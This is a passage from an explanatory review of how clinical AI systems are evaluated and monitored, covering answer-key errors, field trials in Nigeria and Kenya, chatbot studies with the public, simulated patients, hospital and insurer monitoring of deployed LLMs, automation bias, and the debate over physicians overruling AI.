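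Comparing the judge with physicians may not reveal an error in the answer key. Physicians who grade with the key in front of them will often give the same wrong mark as the judge, and the evaluators will report excellent agreement. Evaluators will find the error only if physicians work out some of the answers themselves, as they did for MedCalc-Bench.

Errors in the key can also rank a worse system above a better one. Suppose 27 of 100 answers in a key are wrong, about the rate that Ye and colleagues estimated. System A answers 90 questions correctly, but the key is correct for only 66 of those, so it scores 66. System B answers 76 correctly, and the key is correct for 58 of those. System B also gives the same wrong answer as the key on nine other questions, so it scores 67 and ranks first. This is most likely when an LLM wrote the key and system B is a related model or learned from similar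 text.

Developers use answer keys to train models as well as test them, so errors in the keys can spread into new systems. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of the same small model, rewarding one for matching the original MedCalc-Bench answers and the other for matching the recalculated ones. On the 50 cases that physicians had worked out, the copy trained on the recalculated answers averaged 51.9% late in training, compared with 38.4% for the other copy. The gap was smaller, 8.7 points, on the 887 recalculated cases, where most answers were the same in both keys.

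An old answer key can remain in use after a corrected version is published. MedCalc-Bench's developers have published several revisions since November 2025, but Ye and colleagues came closest to reproducing Anthropic's reported results when they used the original version. Evaluators should therefore report which version of a key they used, and test developers should list every answer they change.

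An hour of a physician's time can be much more useful for checking the answer key than for grading. At ten minutes each, checking 500 reference answers would take 83 hours, while grading all 5,000 answers from ten systems would take 833. Physicians can save more time by starting with questions where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. They should also check some undisputed answers, because the key and the models may share a mistake. If physicians checked 60 undisputed answers at random and found no errors, the error rate among all the undisputed answers would probably be below 5%.

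Keys that physicians write need checking too. The specialist panels in Johannesburg disputed many of the ward doctors' diagnoses. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, warns of a further problem when physicians have systematically underdiagnosed a disease in one group of patients. An AI system that correctly finds the disease in that group will appear to raise false alarms, while one that repeats the physicians' mistake will appear accurate. A tissue sample or the patient's health a year later might expose the error, but rereading the same records may not, because the missing diagnosis was never in them.

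## Checks against patients, laboratory tests and real users

Most of the graders so far, human and automated, judged written text. When that text describes a real patient's care, graders can miss what the clinician overlooked or didn't write down. Researchers can check these grades by having a physician examine the same patient, running laboratory tests, following patients up or watching ordinary people use the system. In the main studies that have done this, AI looked less helpful than it did in the written record.

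### Two groups of physicians in Kano

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. At each of 660 visits, a health worker with three years' training saw the patient and wrote a care plan. An LLM commented on the plan and the health worker revised it, but neither version was used to treat the patient. A physician at the clinic then saw the patient independently and provided the treatment. Research staff also offered patients with relevant symptoms any tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia that the physician had not ordered. Once the results were available, the physician graded the health worker's two plans without being told which one the LLM had influenced.

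For the first few weeks, a software error caused physicians to always see the unassisted plan first, so the researchers used only the 491 later visits for the blinded comparison.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41% in response to the LLM's feedback, and after 95% of visits they said it had helped them provide better care. The physicians who had examined the patients saw much less benefit. They found errors in 64% of the unassisted plans, and the feedback lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Missing drugs and missing care instructions, each a problem in about 40% of plans, became slightly less common, but missed diagnoses did not, and useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. The physicians rated the assisted and unassisted plans equally harmful in about half of cases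 and split almost evenly over which was more harmful in the rest.

Three academic physicians with postgraduate training in family medicine also graded the plans for 59 of the patients, with two graders per patient. They never met the patients, but before grading they read the on-site physician's notes and all the test results. The table compares the two groups' verdicts for these 59 patients.

| Problem in the plan | Academic physicians: unassisted plans | Change with AI | On-site physicians: unassisted plans | Change with AI |
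|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 63% | −16 points | 93% | −4 points |
| Risk of short-term harm | 50% | −13 points | 91% | −5 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20% | −8 points | 47% | −7 points |

The three improvements that the academic physicians saw were all statistically significant, but none of those that the on-site physicians saw were. The academic physicians also picked the assisted plan as less harmful more often than the unassisted plan, by 25 points. The on-site physicians picked the unassisted plan more often, by 7 points, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

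These 59 cases are not typical, because the researchers chose ones where the on-site physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. This helps explain the 93%. With so few patients, the gap between 16 points and 4 could just about be due to chance. The gap in plan preference is harder to attribute to chance.

When the researchers read through the cases, the disagreement seemed to come mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM's feedback led health workers to change these patients' plans, and the academic physicians gave more credit for the change than the on-site physicians did. The academic physicians may have understood the long-term danger better because they had more training. But the on-site physicians had just spoken to the patients, and may have doubted that someone who had come about another problem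 would stick to blood pressure treatment. The study can't show which group was right.

### What the laboratory tests added

Test results can settle some questions that physicians disagree on. The table shows how often each clinician planned a test, and how many patients with an abnormal result that clinician had not planned to test.

| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with symptoms and an abnormal result | 2.6% | 4.2% | 10.9% |
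| Test planned: health worker before AI feedback | 54.4% | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| Test planned: health worker after AI feedback | 50.4% | 11.6% | 14.5% |
| Test planned: physician | 24.0% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Missed: health worker before AI feedback | 0.3% | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Missed: health worker after AI feedback | 0.5% | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| Missed: physician | 1.0% | 3.4% | 10.0% |

The study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon, so the health workers were ordering far too many malaria tests. After the LLM's feedback, they dropped 30 tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that case, the LLM had advised confirming a positive test before treating, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug. The feedback also led to 27 more anaemia tests and 15 more urine tests, but only one of each found anything. The share of wrong treatment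 decisions for these conditions hardly changed from 7.4%.

The on-site physicians also missed much of what the tests showed. They ordered no test for more than nine in ten of the patients with anaemia, though some may have had good reasons, for example if the anaemia looked mild. But if evaluators had used the physicians' plans as the answer key, a health worker's plan that ignored anaemia would usually have passed.

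### A judge that learns from readers of notes

If a developer trained an LLM judge to match the academic physicians' ratings 100% of the time, its ratings for the 59 patients would show that AI feedback cut the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. Neither prediction-powered inference nor more ratings from the same academic physicians would bring that estimate closer to the 4-point reduction based on the on-site physicians' ratings.

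An LLM's ratings don't necessarily match the readers', however. When Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 assess harm in place of the on-site physicians, its ratings also showed a small and insignificant improvement, although it rated far more of the plans as harmful. So when evaluators use physicians' ratings to tune and check a judge, the choice of physicians may matter as much as the choice of model. For at least part of the sample, the ratings should come from physicians who examined the patients.

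Many evaluations involve no patients. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, the Rwandan study, Gemini-2's written answers outscored those of local general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points out of 5. The study can't show whether patients would have fared better with the model's advice.

### Better notes in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has tested an AI tool on a much larger scale. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check what a clinician types during a visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians, most of whom had three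 years of training plus an internship.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. They rated the history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. After an initial month of getting used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%.

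Two physicians rated 1,387 of the visits, with poor agreement on whether there was an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29). Random disagreement like this is not a serious problem here, because it tends to hide a difference between two groups and rarely creates one.

A more serious problem is that all the raters saw only what the clinicians had typed. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. If a clinician asks about allergies but doesn't write down the answer, the record looks incomplete, and a prompt to write it down removes the error without changing the patient's care. Errors in history-taking fell the most, by 32%, which fits this explanation, although the clinicians may also have asked more questions.

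Automated graders estimated a larger benefit from the tool than physicians did. GPT-4.1 and o3 rated the records using the same instructions as the physicians, and on history errors they agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another. Yet they put the fall in treatment errors at 21.5% and 19.1%, compared with the physicians' 13%. An evaluator who checked only agreement on individual visits would have missed this difference. Korom and colleagues suggest that it may have arisen because an LLM had already checked the notes as the clinicians wrote them. Clinicians who revise a note until one OpenAI model no longer flags problems may produce the kind of note that another OpenAI model rates highly.

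Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 61% of patients did not respond.

Patients' later behavior can also be misleading. Patients who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted. A clinic that treated fewer visits elsewhere as a sign of quality could therefore reward unnecessary prescriptions. OpenAI funded this study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason to want an independent trial.

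### A trial with patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and analysed data from 9,347 of their patients.

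The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians independently reviewed each reported event, and a third resolved any disagreement.

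Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. This is weak evidence of benefit, because the direction of the result depends on the adjustment. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician with the tool.

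The panel of physicians also rated 2,000 of the written records. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool, for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan, even though patients in the same trial did not measurably benefit.

These findings can both be true. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits in Korom and colleagues' study, but only about 2% of patients in Agweyu and colleagues' trial had a treatment failure. Even if every failure came from such an error, at most about one error in 25 led to a failure within two weeks. If AI Consult prevented 13% of failures, matching its effect on treatment errors, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Detecting that difference would take about 85,000 patients by the standard formula, and more because each clinician treats many patients. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a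 halving of the failure rate, so its results make a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

The trial also gives some evidence on high blood pressure, which accounted for much of the disagreement in Kano. Clinicians with AI Consult newly diagnosed it in 4.7% of the adults they saw, against 5.5% for the other clinicians, and started treatment slightly less often. Neither difference was significant. The tool and the city differed from those in the Nigerian study, but a hospital shouldn't assume that better blood pressure plans on paper will lead to more treatment.

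Two weeks is also too short to show some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes an infant in Nairobi with a heart defect that the clinician says she would have missed without AI Consult. If she had sent the child home, he might have seemed well when the researchers phoned. One story can't show how often this happens, but when it does, the tool's benefit would not appear in an outcome measured at 14 days.

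### Members of the public and chatbots

Other systems talk to patients directly. Researchers at the University of Oxford tested three such chatbots, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, on scenarios describing ten medical conditions. When given the full scenarios, the models identified the condition 94.9% of the time (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026) and chose the right course of action about 56% of the time (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Science News).

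The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. Some used one of the chatbots, while a comparison group used whatever they would normally turn to, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website. According to The Express Tribune (2026), people with a chatbot identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the comparison group at choosing a course of action and worse at identifying the condition, which people using search tools got right more than 40% of the time. The researchers could see this only because they had included a comparison group.

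The loss was about 60 points for identifying the condition but only about 12 for choosing the course of action, partly because the models were not very good at choosing the action even on their own. Choosing the action matters more for safety, because a person who goes to hospital in time doesn't need to know the name of the disease.

Small differences in wording could lead to dangerous advice. Two participants described the same bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. One mentioned suddenly having "the worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly advised urgent care. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the chatbot said it might be a migraine and advised rest in a dark room.

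Users' vague descriptions are only part of the problem. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that the models had the knowledge to ask the right questions but no training objective that made them ask. A physician who hears "terrible headache" would ask how suddenly it began. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a 1975 study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. A complete written case, like an exam question, already includes the history, so the model doesn't have to ask for it.

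In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers explains that the chatbots often mentioned the right diagnosis but the participants did not always notice or remember it. A physician or an LLM grading the transcripts would have missed this kind of failure too, because they could reasonably mark the chatbot's answer as correct. Finding it required asking the participants what they had concluded.

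The participants were acting out scenarios and were not ill themselves. Real patients might describe their symptoms better because they can feel them, or worse because they are frightened. The three models are also long out of date, although the Gavi article mentions studies of newer ones that point to the same problems.

### Can simulated patients stand in for people?

Recruiting 1,298 people for every new model would be expensive, so developers often have a second LLM play the patient, usually from a short description called a persona. The Oxford researcher who wrote the Gavi article warns that models often do extremely well in these conversations, but that the results may not apply to real people.

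The largest direct comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), comes from outside medicine. It compared 451 people with 31 LLM simulators carrying out the same kinds of task with an AI agent. The simulators were too cooperative, too alike, and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave consistently more favourable feedback. A developer who used them as both users and graders would therefore overestimate both how often the system succeeds and how favourably people would rate it.

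Having physicians check the simulated patients doesn't solve this. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a test based on real general practice records, two senior physicians reviewed 32 simulated consultations. They found the patients' statements plausible and consistent with the records, and the simulator could play vague or disoriented patients convincingly. This is evidence that individual conversations are realistic. But *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which compares simulated users with about 1,000 real chatbot conversations, points out that judging dialogues one at a time can miss differences that appear only across a whole set.

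*The Average Patient* (2026) found such a difference in simulated psychiatric patients. Suppose a questionnaire asks about nine symptoms, each scored from 0 to 3, and two real patients both have a total of 9. One may have severe insomnia, exhaustion and loss of appetite but nothing else, while the other has frequent thoughts of suicide and several milder symptoms. A simulated patient with the same total tends to report nearly every symptom at a middling level. Across 17 models, simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents with the same total. Larger models, published personas and changes to the prompt reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

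A physician might find every one of these average patients believable. But a test with a thousand of them would include few who sleep and eat normally while planning suicide, and the chatbot may handle those patients worst.

Simulated patients are therefore more useful for finding faults than for showing that a system is safe. If a chatbot fails to ask a cooperative simulated patient about chest pain, developers can fix the fault before recruiting volunteers. If it does ask, they still need to test it with people. They could run the same scenarios with a small random sample of real users and use prediction-powered inference to correct the simulated results. This would gain little, however, if an overly cooperative simulator predicted poorly which scenarios real people struggle with.

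### Outcomes as a reference standard

Outcomes can replace some physician opinion with better evidence. A malaria test indicates whether a patient needed malaria treatment more reliably than the opinion of someone reading the notes, and the Kano tests found cases of anaemia that the physicians had also missed. In the Oxford experiment, no physician had to interview the participants, because the researchers only had to compare their answers with the correct answers for ten scenarios.

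Measuring outcomes can also reduce physicians' work. The panel in the Nairobi trial had to read only the events that patients reported by phone. Each event had two reviewers, so the 196 treatment failures took about 400 reviews, plus those for reported events that turned out not to be failures. In the earlier Penda study, by comparison, physicians made more than 7,000 ratings of written records. However, patients in the Nairobi trial could not report problems they didn't know they had, so the panel would have missed those.

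Physicians still had to decide whether a return visit was related to the original illness and whether a prescription had been inappropriate, so the trial's main outcome depended partly on medical opinion. Reports of serious harm needed even more interpretation. During the earlier study, Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports, two of them involving deaths. AI Consult had generated red alerts in both of those cases, but one clinician was in the group that could not see them, and it is unclear whether the other clinician saw them. Reviewers had to reconstruct each visit to judge whether the advice could have helped.

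Good outcome data are also slow and laborious to collect. The trial lost only 90 patients to follow-up because research assistants phoned unreachable patients every day. It finished enrolling patients in July 2025, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026. By then, developers had released several models newer than GPT-4o. Even a trial of this size is far too small to study the rarest and most serious harms. The researchers cite an estimate that this would take more than 100,000 patients.

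A hospital can't repeat such a trial for every update, but it could use data from a completed trial to check a new LLM judge. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the clinicians' notes, the AI's advice and the patients' outcomes, along with the panel's ratings of 2,000 records. Researchers could have an LLM judge grade the notes and see whether its low grades predict treatment failure as well as the physicians' low ratings do. At a failure rate of 2%, the 2,000 records would contain only about 40 failures, and many of those may have happened despite good care. Even an excellent judge would therefore predict failure only weakly, but one that gave its best grades to the visits that ended in treatment failure would be a poor choice for checking the next version of the AI.

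## Monitoring systems already in use

A trial or a benchmark tests one version of a system on past cases. Once a hospital adopts the system, the cases change because a new clinic joins, flu season begins, or staff ask the tool for things that nobody tried during testing. Vendors also replace the underlying model. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which lets Stanford's clinicians question an LLM about a patient's whole record. It concludes that no set of benchmarks could anticipate every use of such a tool.

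Monitoring also has to work without a reference answer. If an AI system advises against a follow-up scan, the evidence that it was wrong may arrive a year later or never. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) lists late or missing answers among the main obstacles to monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that only 9% had a plan for surveillance after release.

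### Checking an output when nobody knows the right answer

Automated checks can compare an AI system's output with the material the system worked from. At Stanford, software splits each ChatEHR summary into single statements and checks each one against the patient's record. It counts a statement with no support as a hallucination and one that contradicts the record as an inaccuracy. In a 10% sample of sessions from September to December 2025, it found an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary.

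The figure of more than two faults per summary depends on the checker. If summaries contain 40 statements each and the checker wrongly flags 3% of sound ones, it will report an average of 1.2 faults per summary even when there are none. The count also gives a wrong date the same weight as a wrong dose. Physicians therefore need to read some of the flagged statements to see how many are real errors and how many matter. They also need to read some of the unflagged ones to look for errors the checker missed.

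The record itself may be wrong. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, a talk at a US National Academies workshop in April 2026, Lee warns that AI that summarizes earlier notes treats any error in them as confirmed history. Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), gave an example at the same workshop. A patient had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, and the decision was to stop it. But the AI scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the note, wrote "Continue tacrolimus." A checker that compared a later summary with that note would find the statement fully supported. Only a recording of the visit, or the memory of someone who was there, would reveal the mistake.

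Fixed tasks are easier to monitor. For tasks such as screening patients for transfer to another hospital, the Stanford team keeps a set of past cases with clinicians' answers and reruns the system on them whenever the underlying model changes. The team also re-extracts some of these patients' records to detect faults in the data feed. Past cases can't show how the system handles a new kind of patient, so clinicians also mark whether they agree with the live output, and the team adds their verdicts to the set.

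The automated judge also needs monitoring. Li and colleagues recommend audit logs, version tracking and periodic re-validation for judges in clinical use. Without a record of versions, a hospital could mistake the effect of an update to the judge for a change in the quality of its notes.

### Anterior's checks on insurance decisions

American insurers often require doctors to get approval before a treatment, a process called prior authorization. The company Anterior sells an AI system that reads the patient's records and the insurer's guidelines, then either approves the request or passes it to a clinician. *Mission-Critical Evals at Scale* (Lovejoy, 2025) explains how the company monitors these decisions. Lovejoy is a doctor who works there as an engineer, so this is the company's own account.

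In Lovejoy's example, a question in a guideline is whether the patient has had a brain scan "suspicious" for multiple sclerosis. The AI found a scan consistent with the disease and answered yes. The answer was wrong because doctors use "suspicious" only when the diagnosis is unconfirmed, and this patient's diagnosis was already confirmed. Lovejoy thinks a mistake like this might occur once in 1,000 or even 10,000 cases.

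Clinicians can't read everything at this scale. Lovejoy assumes that each can review about 100 cases a day, so checking half of 1,000 daily decisions takes five clinicians. Checking half of 10,000 takes 50, more than the company's whole staff at the time. Reviewing only 5% of those 10,000 takes five, but at 100,000 decisions a day, reviewing 5% takes 50 again.

Anterior scores every decision automatically before anyone knows the right answer. An LLM judge, sometimes combined with other methods, estimates how likely the decision is to be correct. The company uses these scores to estimate its accuracy on all cases, including those nobody reads. A rule then combines the score with the cost of the procedure, the risk of bias and past error rates to decide which cases clinicians should read first. A doubtful case can go to a more expensive model, an on-call clinician or the insurer's own staff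 before the decision goes out. Clinicians write down what was wrong, and Anterior turns their comments into reference answers for later tests. It also compares their verdicts with the automated scores to see how far it can trust the scores.

The rule for choosing cases involves a medical judgment, because the chance of a mistake doesn't show how much harm it would do. Suppose the check estimates a 10% chance that approving a routine knee scan is wrong, and a 2% chance that delaying a scan for suspected cancer is wrong. If the second mistake would do 20 times as much harm, its expected harm is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, compared with 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the knee scan. A clinician should read the cancer case first, even though that decision is less likely to be wrong.

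According to Lovejoy, fewer than ten clinical experts can review tens of thousands of cases this way, while a competitor has hired over 800 nurses. Lovejoy also reports that the automated scores agree with the reviewers about as well as the reviewers agree with one another. But that comparison covers only cases that people reviewed. If the reviewers mostly read doubtful cases, the comparison gives little information about the cases scored with confidence, and Lovejoy does not mention a random sample of those.

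The same gap could affect fairness checks. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) compared the system's error rates between groups of patients, using 7,166 human-reviewed cases. Error rates are a sensible measure because guidelines legitimately differ between groups, so equal approval rates would not show fairness. However, if an automated check missed more errors in one group and reviewers read only flagged cases, that group would appear to receive better decisions than it did.

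### Why clinicians must also read unflagged cases

In theory, escalation can guarantee that physicians see most of the bad outputs, but only if someone has measured how many the automated check misses. Suppose a company makes 10,000 decisions a day and 100 are wrong. The check flags 300 decisions, including 70 of the wrong ones, and three clinicians read all 300. Then hospitals change the format of their records and the check gets worse. It still flags 300 decisions but catches only 40 of the wrong ones.

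| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions per day | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions that clinicians find among those flagged | 70 | 40 |
| Error rate if the company counts only these | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Wrong decisions that go out | 30 | 60 |
| Errors in a random sample of 200 unflagged decisions a day, over 30 days | 19 | 37 |

If clinicians read only flagged cases, the company will think its error rate has nearly halved when twice as many wrong decisions are reaching patients. Two more clinicians reading 200 random unflagged decisions a day would reveal the problem within weeks. This would bring the total to five clinicians, the number Lovejoy allows for 10,000 decisions.

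The sample also gives an estimate of the total number of errors in unflagged decisions. The clinicians read about one in 50 of these decisions, so the 19 errors they found in a month suggest that more than 900 went out, with a plausible range of roughly 550 to 1,450. The company can sample dangerous kinds of decision more heavily, as long as every case has some chance of selection and the estimate accounts for those chances.

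A random sample can still miss very rare errors, such as the mistake about "suspicious" scans. Once a clinician finds one example by any means, the company can search its other decisions for the same pattern.

### Reports from hospitals

Hospitals have begun to publish monitoring results, but in the most detailed reports the users chose which outputs to give feedback on. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM tool in the record system of an academic medical center. Users could give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and did so in 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%) between September 2025 and April 2026. Residents used the tool often but rarely gave feedback, while nurses gave feedback much more often.

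During the test period, about 39% of rated answers got a thumbs-down. This doesn't measure the share of bad answers overall, because annoyed users may be more likely to click. Users may also give a thumbs-down to a correct answer they find too long, or a thumbs-up to an answer containing a false statement they don't notice.

The researchers also tried to predict, before the tool answered, whether the user would reject the answer. A simple statistical model trained on earlier feedback was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for always predicting that the user would accept. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge with the same information about the question, the user's job and the department but no past feedback to learn from, was right 55% of the time. A hospital's own records of what its staff rejected may therefore be more useful than a general model's guess.

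Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI system drafted summaries each night for physicians to use if they wished. The system wrote 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, and physicians used its text for 219 of those discharges. They gave feedback on 100 summaries, noting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged that 88 would have had no potential for harm if left unedited, and that one would probably have caused moderate harm.

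The university's article calls the errors rare, which is true of hallucinations but not of omissions. The sample is also likely to make the system look better than it is, because physicians commented on 40% of the summaries they used but only 7% of those they didn't use, and they may have rejected some for being bad. Even if the 100 sampled summaries were typical, finding no severe harm among them would show only that the rate of severe harm was probably below 3%.

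UCSF's monitoring platform tracks changes that nobody would notice in a single note. Yazdany reported that the average progress note grew about 5%, from 5,683 to 5,961 characters. Longer notes are not necessarily worse, but Yazdany also found that AI-written plans often left out the reasoning behind a choice of drug or test. A check for false statements would not catch this omission.

### Undue trust, undue distrust and fatigue

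All these arrangements depend on a person noticing errors in text that usually reads well. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore that measured how bad advice affects physicians. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the AI's suggestions on three of the cases. These physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others averaged 84.9%. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 23 points per altered case.

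In an American study that Bihorac also describes, 457 clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI, their accuracy fell 11.3 points below their unaided baseline. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the AI had used did little to help. Both experiments used far more errors than a good system would make, so they measure how strongly AI errors sway clinicians rather than how much harm AI does in everyday use.

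In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents at NYU Langone Health had three minutes to edit each summary, and they changed less of the text when an AI had written it. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions and found more invented statements in those that had started as AI drafts. The residents did not know which drafts an AI had written, so faith in AI can't explain the result, although Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* connects it to the tendency to trust polished AI output. The AI drafts may have contained more inventions to begin with, or their fluent style may have hidden them. In either case, telling staff to be sceptical of AI would not be enough.

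People can also trust AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports on a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI model read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of them. Seeing its output did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight. AI advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was unsure. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposes letting AI read the cases it is confident about and giving radiologists the rest.

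There is less evidence for fatigue. Lee describes a physician who signs an AI-written note in five seconds between patients, but does not measure how often this happens. The workload of auditing is still a reason to worry. A clinician who reviews 100 cases in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. In the random sample above, only about one decision in 320 is wrong, so the clinician would meet an error roughly every three working days and could be right 99.7% of the time by approving everything without reading it.

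Two bored reviewers would therefore agree on nearly every case. Planting known errors among the cases is a better test, and evaluators can do the same for automated judges. Five planted errors a day would make up 5% of a clinician's reviews and provide 100 tests in a working month. The company should also mix flagged and unflagged cases in one queue, without labeling them, because a reviewer who knows that software has already passed a case may read it less carefully.

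### The argument that physicians make better AI worse

In August 2026 *JAMA* published an essay arguing that physicians who correct a superior AI system will tend to make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarizes the essay. The essay's authors are the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the researcher Abe Baker-Butler, and Neal and Vinod Khosla, who both have financial interests in medical AI. They predict that AI will be ready to handle "some, maybe many" medical workflows alone by 2030.

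Part of their evidence concerns AI alone. Physician evaluators rated Google's AMIE system better than physicians at taking a history in 159 simulated consultations. OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of the 302 cases they attempted from that set. In a trial with real patients, people with diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

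*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments, mostly outside medicine. Combining people with AI improved performance when the people were better than the AI and worsened it when the AI was better. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to pool 420 papers on generative AI. Teams of people and AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

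Few experiments tested the AI alone, so the second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, and results varied widely. Teams also tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though this finding is exploratory. The *JAMA* paper also cites a review of 52 clinical studies in which teams did not beat AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes what appears to be the same review and adds that AI generally improved clinicians' performance. Clinicians who weighed the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence with the AI.

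In *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel says that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who overrule it will mostly introduce errors. For example, if an AI gets 10 of 10,000 cases wrong, a physician who checks them all might catch eight of the errors but wrongly change 1% of the right answers, about 100, leaving 102 errors instead of 10. If the AI got 1,000 wrong, a physician with the same rates would cut the errors to 290. At those rates, checking helps when the AI is wrong in more than about 1.2% of cases.

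This arithmetic supports escalating flagged decisions to physicians rather than removing physicians. In the insurance example, 23% of flagged decisions were wrong, so the physician's corrections would do far more good than harm. Only 0.3% of unflagged decisions were wrong, so routinely overruling them would be harmful on balance.

Some physicians accept much of the argument. Prasad, a physician and commentator, says it is "absolutely possible" that AI alone will beat a doctor working with AI. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, agrees that doctors may sometimes get in the way, but thinks the essay undervalues what they do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. Emanuel and Baker-Butler, in a reply that Wachter published, cite a study of 461 real visits in which an AI chatted with the patient first. Physicians who saw both the patient and the AI's advice still made worse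 treatment recommendations than the AI.

Others object that nobody has shown superiority in ordinary care. The cardiologist Eric Topol called it unproven because the studies did not involve real-world medicine, and Emanuel conceded to Southwick that few studies had taken place in real clinical situations. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) concludes much the same about the comparisons it reviews. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji cites the Nairobi trial, where AI improved the written records but did not measurably reduce treatment failures.

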